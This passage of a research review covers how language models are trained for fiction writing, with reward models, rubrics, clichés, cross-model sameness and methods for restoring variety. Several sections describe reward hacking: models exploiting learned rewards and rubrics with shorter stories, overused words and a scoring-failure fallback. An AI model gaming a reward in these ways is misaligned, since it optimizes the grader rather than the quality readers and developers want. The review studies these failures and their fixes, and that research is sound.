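| Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The reward model scored the stories written under penalties 1.26 points lower than the unpenalized ones. If the Bradley–Terry formula still held for such stories, readers would prefer the unpenalized ones about 78% of the time. EQ-Bench ranked the penalized stories higher.

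The evidence that reward hacking occurred is stronger than the evidence that the penalties made the stories better. Anyone can count how often "galactic" appears, but the EQ-Bench scores came from GLM 5.2, the same model that wrote the penalties. Some of the gain may therefore come from the trained model learning to avoid what GLM scores poorly. Two other judges confirmed the benefit in counseling, but the researchers did not run that check for fiction, and the fiction scores did not come from human readers.

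Baldo and colleagues tried to repair a counseling reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with ones showing the discovered flaws. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a model trained against it still hacked it, mostly through different habits.

### Training on a written rubric

A rubric replaces the single learned score with criteria that people can read. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used one to train Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, to write stories of up to 4,000 words. During training, Gemini 3 Flash graded each story on six strengths, such as narrative arc and character depth, worth up to 100 points in total. It subtracted up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault, including generic language, over-explanation and weak dialogue. It could also add or subtract up to 8 points for merits or failures that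 the rubric did not cover, and it had to quote the story as evidence.

The researchers revised the rubric as they saw how models responded to it. Models trained toward the listed strengths wrote purple prose, so the team added a penalty for overwrought language. Shorter stories also scored too well because they had fewer sentences that could contain faults. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, so a story a quarter as long as requested kept half its reward. The multiplier could not fall below 0.15.

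They also brought published fiction into the training. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and the sixth member of the group was a human-written story from which a language model had worked out the prompt. The training data contained 1,388 such stories by 431 authors. The human story's advantage was

A* = α · (r* − μ) / σ

where r* is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's five rewards, and α rises to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the five stories average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a human story that scores 0.7 has an advantage of 0.8. This gives the model something to learn from even when its own stories all score about the same. But the rubric still decides what counts as good. If a human story scored below the model's average, training would make it less likely.

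GPT-5.4 graded the results with the same rubric:

| Writer | All stories | Requests for 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| After SFT on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| After rubric training without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| After rubric training with human stories (POLARIS) | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Published human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 |

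Most of the improvement came from the rubric. The human stories helped little overall but more on long requests, although the researchers trained each version only once. Training on imitation alone gave very poor results, unlike in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o was trained on short passages by one author at a time.

GPT-5.4's stories also scored higher overall on the rubric than the published human ones. GPT-5.4 was grading its own stories, but two Gemini models also scored them higher on an earlier version of the rubric, so self-preference doesn't fully explain the result. The expert readers in earlier studies strongly preferred human fiction to prompted AI fiction. Those studies used older models, but the difference is a reason to doubt that the rubric measures what those readers value.

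Rajendhran and colleagues also asked two freelancers with experience in copyediting or other writing to rate 60 texts without knowing which model wrote them. Counting ties as half, POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the original model (95% confidence interval 55–80%) and 51% of comparisons with a model three times its size. There were only 20 prompts, many of which were not for fiction, and the two raters agreed only moderately. The results support the training recipe as a whole, but the study did not compare the rubric with any other reward.

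The raters praised the trained model's voice but also found jargon-heavy passages and contradictory details that the rubric had missed. One ghost story, which began by measuring rooms "in latency", received an automatic score of 83 out of 100. One rater gave it 4 out of 5, while the other gave it 1 and commented, "Not scary. Not a ghost story". On a separate rubric for purple prose, where higher is worse, the trained model's stories averaged 14.5 out of 20 even with the added penalty, compared with 15.5 for the original model and 6.8 for GPT-5.4.

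### Mixed rewards and what developers disclose

Most recent systems combine several reward signals. Rajendhran and colleagues tested LongWriter-Zero, which had separate trained rewards for length, quality and formatting. When they asked it for stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words, its median output was about 11,000 words. The test differed from its training, which was for very long texts, but much of the length was repetition. Across all requested lengths, 58% of the lines in a typical output repeated earlier lines word for word.

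*Writer-R1* (2026) adds up a rubric's item scores and divides by the maximum, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. If the scoring fails, the text receives 0.4. A story that deserves 0.3 would therefore receive a higher reward if the scoring failed, so a model could learn to write text that makes it fail.

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has published two detailed accounts of training for writing, *Writing-Zero* and *Rewarding Creativity*. *Rewarding Creativity* trained a 72-billion-parameter model with a judge that explains its reasoning before choosing between two stories. The judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. In human comparisons on 300 prompts, the trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% of the time and lost 25%. Annotators preferred it 62.7% of the time to a version trained the same way but with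 the Bradley–Terry reward model.

This is better evidence than an automatic benchmark, but it doesn't show that reasoning judges are always the better reward. A Bradley–Terry model that does little better than chance is a weak baseline, and Fein and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model matched the accuracy of a model that compared stories directly. The paper is also inconsistent about where its training labels came from. The main text attributes more than 4,000 of them to screenwriters, while an appendix attributes the preference data to language models.

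Other large developers have also used rubric-based rewards. Baldo and colleagues cite reports on the DeepSeek and Kimi models as examples. These examples are about open-ended tasks in general, so they do not show how either company trains its models to write fiction.

### Learned judgment against written criteria

The main argument for a learned reward is that readers can recognize a good story without being able to explain why. A reward model can learn what they value from their choices alone, including qualities nobody thought to list. But it also learns mistakes from those choices, and developers may not notice them until the stories written by the model they are training have changed.

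A rubric makes some mistakes easier to find and correct, as when Rajendhran and colleagues added the penalty for purple prose. But it rewards only the qualities it lists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem, which comes from adding up the criteria. A response can fail a critical requirement and recover the points by meeting easier ones. For example, a story with lifeless characters could make up the lost points with vivid scenery.

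Experiments in medicine and science show that a better grader solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the stronger grader, judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one, whose answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Training on fiction could fail in the same way if a rubric rewards the presence of sensory detail or subtext more reliably than their effect on the story.

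Researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random set of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may stop the model from relying on a single criterion, but it can't add a quality that the full rubric lacks. The method in *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

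Researchers can also combine the two kinds of reward by having people name the criteria and training a model to score each one. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) did this in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, though they scored feedback on stories rather than the stories themselves. They trained three scorers on human ratings of whether feedback identified the main problem, was specific to the story and would improve it, then averaged the scores. In a separate human evaluation, these scorers correlated with overall ratings at 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a group of prompted language-model judges. The difference is small, but it suggests that training on human ratings can help even after the criteria have been written down.

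Dynalize instead uses a learned reward to judge what is good, and written criteria only to identify what has gone wrong. This division is sensible because it is easier to describe a flaw that has appeared in many stories than to define quality in advance. No experiment has yet compared this approach with a full rubric on the same model and prompts, using human readers as judges.

Written penalties can still discourage legitimate techniques. Dynalize's list penalizes repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain, building a world as an allegory for an emotion, and inserting documents into the narrative, all of which skilled writers do. Baldo and colleagues recognize that a habit may be harmless once and a problem only when it appears everywhere, but their judge scores one story at a time and subtracts half a point for an allegory no matter how many other stories contain one. Scaling each penalty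 by how common the habit is across a batch would reduce the penalty for an occasional allegory to almost nothing.

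## Where clichés and sameness in AI prose come from

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for a story 5,000 times each, with requests as open as "Tell me a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of the stories, "keeper" in 48% and the name Elias in 27%. Mara and Elara were also common names. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

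In one of Gemini's stories, the keeper Elias is "composed of salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears", and his lighthouse "did not guide ships; it signaled to the stars". The salt and solitude are a cliché, a worn image that a reader can dislike in a single story. The "did not X; it Y" construction is a tic, harmless once but tiresome when a model repeats it across stories. The lighthouse is an example of sameness between models, because all four wrote about lighthouses far more often than people do. Researchers call the loss of variety across many outputs homogenization, whether within one model or between several.

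A preference pair can record a reader's dislike of a cliché, but not their dislike of seeing a character named Elias for the hundredth time, because the reader compares only two stories.

### Tracing Elias through the training data

Hamilton and Mimno searched for the words in text a model could have learned them from, including 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and 272,600 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts. They could search training data only for OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes it. The table gives occurrences per million words. Post-training means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the stages that follow it.

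| Word | AI stories | Published novels | r/WritingPrompts | Fiction in OLMo's web data | Stories in OLMo's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Elias is about 900 times as common in the AI stories as in published novels, so the models are not reproducing the frequencies of human fiction. The names are more common in the post-training stories than anywhere else Hamilton and Mimno looked, but they are still rare. Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories (3.8%) contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the preference data used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The SFT data still holds more than two-thirds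 of the stories with these words because it is much larger.

These figures suggest that the later stages are the more likely source, but they don't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. If Elias is just as common in the rejected stories, DPO gives the model no direct reason to use the name more. Some of the preference data also came from other models. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers, 13.8% of the stories contain at least one of the words. OLMo may have inherited the habit from earlier models, but it would still be unclear where those models got it.

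The requests differ too. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and the users who requested it presumably asked for particular characters. Hamilton and Mimno's own requests left everything open. A closer comparison would use only training stories written for equally open requests, and lighthouses may be more common in those stories. Hamilton and Mimno say that more complex prompts gave similar results, but they report no figures.

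How often a word appears in OLMo's post-training stories is also a poor guide to how often OLMo writes it. OLMo uses "Elara" about 61 times as often as it appears in those stories and "lighthouse" 194 times as often, but "mayor" only 10 times as often. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of these stories, leaving inoffensive characters such as lighthouse keepers and clockmakers.

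### Variety at each stage of training

The Allen Institute also releases OLMo as it stood after each stage of training, so researchers can see when variety disappears. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo and the versions after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They cut each human story at four points, had each version write five continuations from every cut, and compared these with what the writer had written next. The stories included 3,023 from the *New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing site.

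To measure theme, they represented each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. Distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same mean as four distances of 2, but only the uneven series scores above zero. A high score means a story dwells on some subjects and leaps between others.

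For emotion, a classifier gave every sentence one dominant label, such as conflict or neutral. For style, the researchers measured how much the continuations of different stories varied, relative to the human originals. The results for the *New Yorker* stories were:

| Measure | Human | Base | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
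| Sentences of surprise, curiosity or conflict | 41% | 79% | 69% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 19% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variance in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The base model and the SFT version differed in their prompts as well as their training. The base model received only the opening of a story, while the later versions were also told to continue it in the same style. To separate the effects, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as plain text. This alone reduced its variance in style from 3.02 to 0.70, most of the drop that SFT had seemed to cause. The instruction did not make themes more uniform, and the share of emotional sentences stayed well above the human level. On the other two collections, the instruction changed little.

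The step from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret because both versions received the same instruction. DPO made themes more even, cut the share of emotional sentences to roughly half that in human stories, and reduced variance in style. RLVR then changed little. Across five continuations of the same opening, variance in style was 83% of the base model's level after SFT, 37% after DPO and 43% after RLVR. Comparing continuations of the same opening is a fairer test of lost variety than the comparison with human stories, which compares one model with many authors.

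SFT had less consistent effects. On the StoryStar openings, variance in style rose from 0.95 to 1.45 after SFT, then fell to 0.31 after DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that a model can end up either less or more varied than the texts it imitates, depending on the model and the dataset.

*New Yorker* fiction lost the most emotional intensity because it started with the most. Surprise, curiosity and conflict made up 41% of the sentences in its human-written stories, compared with 25% for the workshop stories and 23% for StoryStar. After RLVR, the shares fell to 21%, 19% and 17%. The continuations of the three collections also became almost identical in style, although the human-written *New Yorker* stories had been very different from the rest. The pattern was different for theme, where StoryStar lost about as much unevenness as the *New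 Yorker*.

Li and colleagues argue that training does more than tone down melodrama and smooth erratic prose as a good editor would, because the trained model ends up well below the human level of emotion, and *New Yorker* stories have already been professionally edited. But their measures do not show that the continuations are worse, since a story with more neutral sentences may be subtle or dull, and the researchers did not ask readers which these were.

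Writing from three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, also became less emotional and more even in theme between the base model and the final assistant. Li and colleagues did not test the intermediate training stages, so these results support the direction of the change but not its link to DPO.

### How a preference for the familiar narrows writing

Pooling the preferences of readers who disagree pushes a model toward the majority's taste, but training on preferences can narrow its writing even when all readers agree. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text when quality is equal. It cites psychological research on mere exposure and on people's liking for text that is easy to process.

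They use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is, and assume that the reward adds this to true quality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here α is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β), as in ordinary preference optimization. The bias contributes a factor of exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

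π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose two stories are equally good and the reference model writes them 60% and 40% of the time. Without the bias, training leaves these shares unchanged. With the bias and an α/β of 4, training raises both shares to the fifth power, giving 0.078 and 0.010. Rescaled to add up to 1, the shares become 88% and 12%.

The same arithmetic shows how a name that is rare in the training data could still dominate a model's stories, provided that every alternative is rarer. Suppose the reference model gives Elias a 3% chance of being the hero's name and each of 97 other names a 1% chance. If these probabilities are raised to the fifth power and rescaled to sum to 100%, Elias has a 71% chance. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the probabilities OLMo gives to different names at each stage of training.

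*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of predictability and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both clearly above zero.

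But equally correct answers can differ in quality. A predictable answer may be clearer or better organized, and if so, part of the estimated bias is a preference for good writing. Also, HelpSteer contains answers to general requests, and readers of fiction may value surprise more.

The estimates can't be used directly in the formula either, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a story of 500 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.001 in the formula. Even with a β that makes the per-token ratio 4, the two stories would stay at almost exactly 60% and 40%, and Elias would gain almost nothing from being the most likely name.

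The bias would still matter when one story is more predictable than another throughout. If its tokens are more predictable by 0.4 on average, its reward rises by 0.23 points, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies its odds by about 10. The measured bias therefore explains smooth, clichéd prose better than it explains a recurring name.

### The "not X but Y" construction

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives a typical example of AI prose: "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Cicero and Quintilian discussed such corrections two thousand years ago. People still need them to clear up misunderstandings, but they become a tic when a writer keeps denying things nobody has suggested.

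*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y", *bushi X, ershi Y*. In answers to 1,061 prompts, five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers did in a separate collection of texts. The researchers then asked whether each use had a purpose. A use was substantive if the context gave a reason to reject X and the rejection told the reader something new. It was optional if correct but unneeded, and defective if it was false, misattributed a view or confused the reader.

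Of 307 uses by the models, 53% were optional and 1% were defective. Of 33 human uses, 33% were optional. The gap in purpose is less certain than the gap in frequency, because the human sample is small and a Claude model labeled the models' uses, though the researchers audited its labels.

It is unclear whether fiction has this problem. Boggia compared three Claude models with human writers in seven genres of English. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the human speakers used it 14.9 times. In fiction, the models used it 4.1 times, against 7.5 in stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. The difference in fiction could easily be due to chance, and the one in speeches would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. Conan Doyle's stories are also an old baseline for judging modern prose. The evidence on causes therefore comes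 mostly from other kinds of writing.

Some of that evidence points to the models that grade writing. Peng and colleagues edited answers to change only how they used the "not X, but Y" construction. When a correction was optional, three of five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in 68–77% of comparisons, excluding ties. One had a weaker preference and one favored the reversed order. Two language-model judges favored keeping the "not X" part even when nothing in the context called for it, although GPT-6.1-sol's preference was slight. Neither judge's preference was stronger when the context did call for it. One answer claimed that Messi's World Cup title was due to decades of sacrifice and not to the fact that he finally won. A judge called this "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

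Human raters tend to favor answers that contain "rather than", a phrase similar to "not X but Y". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined "rather than" and similar phrases in four preference datasets. In the two rated by people, answers containing "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being preferred, after adjusting for length. In the two rated by GPT models, the figures were 1.09 and 0.99. The GPT raters disfavored "not X but Y", so raters don't treat all forms of contrast alike. Answers that contain these phrases may also be better in other ways, which could explain some of the preference.

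To isolate the effect of "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues removed the clause it introduced from 424 sentences in research papers or replaced it with a clause of equal length that made no contrast. Four reward models scored the original sentences higher than both edited versions. Length accounted for most, but not all, of the originals' advantage over the shortened sentences.

Instructions can also encourage contrasts such as "not X but Y". UltraFeedback randomly told models from 2023 to be helpful, to be honest or to follow some other principle. Asking for honesty raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% compared with asking for helpfulness, perhaps because naming an exaggerated claim and rejecting it looks careful.

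Findings differ on whether preference optimization itself makes the habit more common. Peng and colleagues found that use of the Mandarin construction rose after SFT in all five open model families they tested, and rose again after DPO in the two that had a DPO version, including Tülu 3. But Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 write English research papers and found no consistent rise in "rather than" after SFT. The open models also used the Mandarin construction less than people in most cases. Heavy use is concentrated in commercial models, so its cause may lie in training data and methods that their developers have not published.

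Preference labels have a further weakness for any tic, which is that its cost builds up across uses. Two of the researchers judged 8% and 12% of the "rather than" phrases in papers from 2026 annoying, and they seldom picked the same ones. If a reader finds each use annoying with probability p, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10% and the phrase is used eight times, the average for these papers, the probability is 57%. Someone comparing two short answers may see the phrase once and find it thoughtful. Training can then spread it through everything the model writes, just as training on Reddit votes spread "galactic" through a model's stories.

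### Sameness between models

According to Dhingra's summary, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that a model's repeated answers converge on the same ideas and that independently trained models converge on similar ones. Xu and colleagues found that stories with different wording still share many plot elements, so measures based on vocabulary alone can miss some of the sameness.

In Hamilton and Mimno's results, some details are largely specific to one model, while others are common to all four. The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, about 10,800 times per million words compared with 9 in Claude's. Mara appears mostly in GPT's stories and Elara mostly in OLMo's. But "lighthouse" appears more than 1,300 times per million words in each model's stories. The 88.3% figure therefore combines repetition within each model with similarity between models.

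Shared training data is one possible reason. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably learned from preference data like OLMo's, but three of the four developers do not publish theirs. Models can also learn from one another's writing. About three-quarters of OLMo's post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. Those stories contain the 11 words less often than the other post-training stories do, so they can't be the whole explanation.

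### Sameness among people who write with AI

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, giving writers AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. A judge who rates one story at a time would miss this similarity.

Later work found similar effects outside fiction. Dhingra reports that Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who used a language model came up with more similar ideas. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays written with a trained assistant varied less than those written with a base model. This fits the loss of variety between OLMo's base and final versions and suggests that a model's training affects how similar its users' writing becomes.

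*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and language models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their essays after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the revisions by meaning. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region of meaning that no human essay occupied. This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. Since all the essays were on one topic, the shared direction may be specific to it.

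Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users more often said their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But participants with access chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

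## Methods that restore variety to AI writing

Researchers have tried to reverse this sameness at three points: when a finished model generates text, when developers train it on preferences, and when they select or edit its training texts. Methods applied to a finished model take the fewest resources, and some need only a different prompt.

### Raising the temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.

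Most low-probability tokens are mistakes, however, and very few are original. Suppose that at each point in a story 50 suitable tokens share 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the other 0.1%. Raising T from 1 to 1.2 makes an unsuitable token ten times as likely, so a 500-token story contains five of them on average instead of 0.5. The same change has little effect on a strong habit. If the model names a character Elara 90% of the time at T = 1 and picks each of ten other names 1% of the time, it still picks Elara 81% of the time at T = 1.2.

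In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Adjusting the temperature did not solve the problem, and quality fell sharply. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that assistants' answers stayed similar at high temperatures. They attribute part of the sameness to the fixed template that marks where each turn of a chat begins.

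Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. This prevents much of the nonsense but leaves the most likely tokens in place.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who traced sameness to typicality bias, also proposed a remedy that needs only a prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five responses with a probability for each, and can also ask that every probability be below 10%. They reason that a trained model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, but will most likely give a varied set if asked for a range of jokes.

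Researchers asked models for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In three examples from direct prompting, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories with different plots. In one, a childhood friend emails to say he has moved to Patagonia. In another, the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third, a DJ collapses behind his turntables.

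With verbalized sampling, poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as with direct prompting. The researchers also measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at each stage of training. The base model scored 45%. After DPO, the model scored 11% with direct prompting and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so changing the prompt recovered much of the lost variety.

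People recruited online rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, and the probabilities added little, but the list alone did almost nothing for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both requests on simple questions with many correct answers and found that asking for probabilities didn't help overall. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%, respectively. These questions didn't involve writing stories, so the results don't contradict the ratings in the table, but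 they suggest that the benefit of asking for probabilities depends on the task.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%. That figure matches the rise for poems in the table, so it measures how varied the poems seemed to the raters, who did not say which they liked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality. Asking for several responses at once lowered the quality scores somewhat, though less for larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

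### Suppressing overused phrases

A more direct approach is to find the words and phrases a model overuses and block them. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had each model write 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit. They divided the frequency of each word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing, and listed those with the highest ratios. For Gemma 3 12B, "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text, and "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as common. Different model families overused different words and phrases, so each family needs its own list.

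The ratio measures how distinctive a phrase is, not how often readers meet it. A word that people almost never use gets a very high ratio even if the model uses it only occasionally. One of the best-known tics, "It's not X, it's Y", was only 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing.

The simplest way to block a phrase is to ban its first token, but this also blocks every other word that starts with that token. For example, if a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", blocking "catatonic" this way also blocks "cat". Paech and colleagues' sampler instead acts only after the whole phrase has appeared. It returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and samples again using min-p. The strength s runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (in effect a total ban).

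At intermediate strengths, the model can still use a listed word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "Tapestry" a 99% probability and "Mural" 0.05%. With s at 0.2, the sampler cuts "Tapestry" to 0.99%. "Mural" is only about a twentieth as likely as that, below the min-p cutoff of a tenth of the top word's probability, so the sampler lets "Tapestry" through.

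This backtracking cut writing speed by 69% with 1,000 listed patterns and 96% with 8,000, so the researchers also used the list to train the model. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the story so far, the token that began the listed phrase and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives include "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training makes the alternatives more likely relative to the rejected token until they lead by a set margin, and keeps the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

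Ordinary DPO on the same data has no such stopping point, and it did much more damage to Gemma 3 12B:

| Training | Patterns listed | Fall in listed patterns | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| Paech and colleagues' method | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Paech and colleagues' method | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
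| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

GPT-5 gave the quality scores, and the researchers call for human raters to repeat the test. Removing thousands of clichés changed the model's phrasing but did not make its overall vocabulary more varied, as the last column shows.

A blocked phrase can also return in another form. Paech and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which banned words reappeared with small spelling changes or in related forms, and Boggia warns that paraphrasing easily gets around a ban on the words that open a "not X but Y" construction. The sampler can search for sentence patterns as well as fixed phrases, which reduced one small model's use of the construction to zero. But counting listed patterns can't reveal new tics. To find those, researchers would have to compare the retrained model's writing with human text again.

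### Rewarding difference during training

Preference pairs miss repetition across many stories, but a training objective can penalize it by comparing each story with many others for the same prompt. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, built this into DPO by changing how much each preference pair counts:

loss = −δ_w · log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

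Here y_w is the preferred story, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. Without δ_w, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The weight δ_w measures how much the preferred story differs in meaning or style from the other stories for prompt x. The researchers scaled the weights so that the most typical story for each prompt gets 0 and the average is 1. For example, four stories might have weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. The model learns nothing from pairs in which the most typical story was preferred, and most from pairs in which the most unusual one was preferred.

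They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on stories and upvotes from r/WritingPrompts. Its stories were almost as varied in meaning as the human ones, and scored slightly below GPT-4o's on a reward model trained on the same forum's votes. Quality fell when each prompt had only four stories, probably because more of the weights were zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but made the stories somewhat less varied.

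Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They found the trained model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and more often thought it contained the best story (68% to 24%). They also judged the new method's sets more varied than ordinary DPO's (62% to 26%), but its lead on quality (50% to 34%) could be chance. The evaluators read summaries, so clumsy prose would not have counted against a story.

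Some of the variety may also come from straying from the prompt. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o wrote repeatedly about a new king's self-doubt. The trained model wrote about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a couple sheltering from a storm. The summaries of the last two stories have no obvious connection to a king.

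Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed which responses go into each pair. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The chosen response is the most unusual of the high-scoring responses, and the rejected one is the most common of the low-scoring ones. A threshold ρ sets how wide those groups are. If scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30%, the chosen response must score at least 9 and the rejected one at most 5. In their most successful version, a response is more unusual the lower the probability the model gave it.

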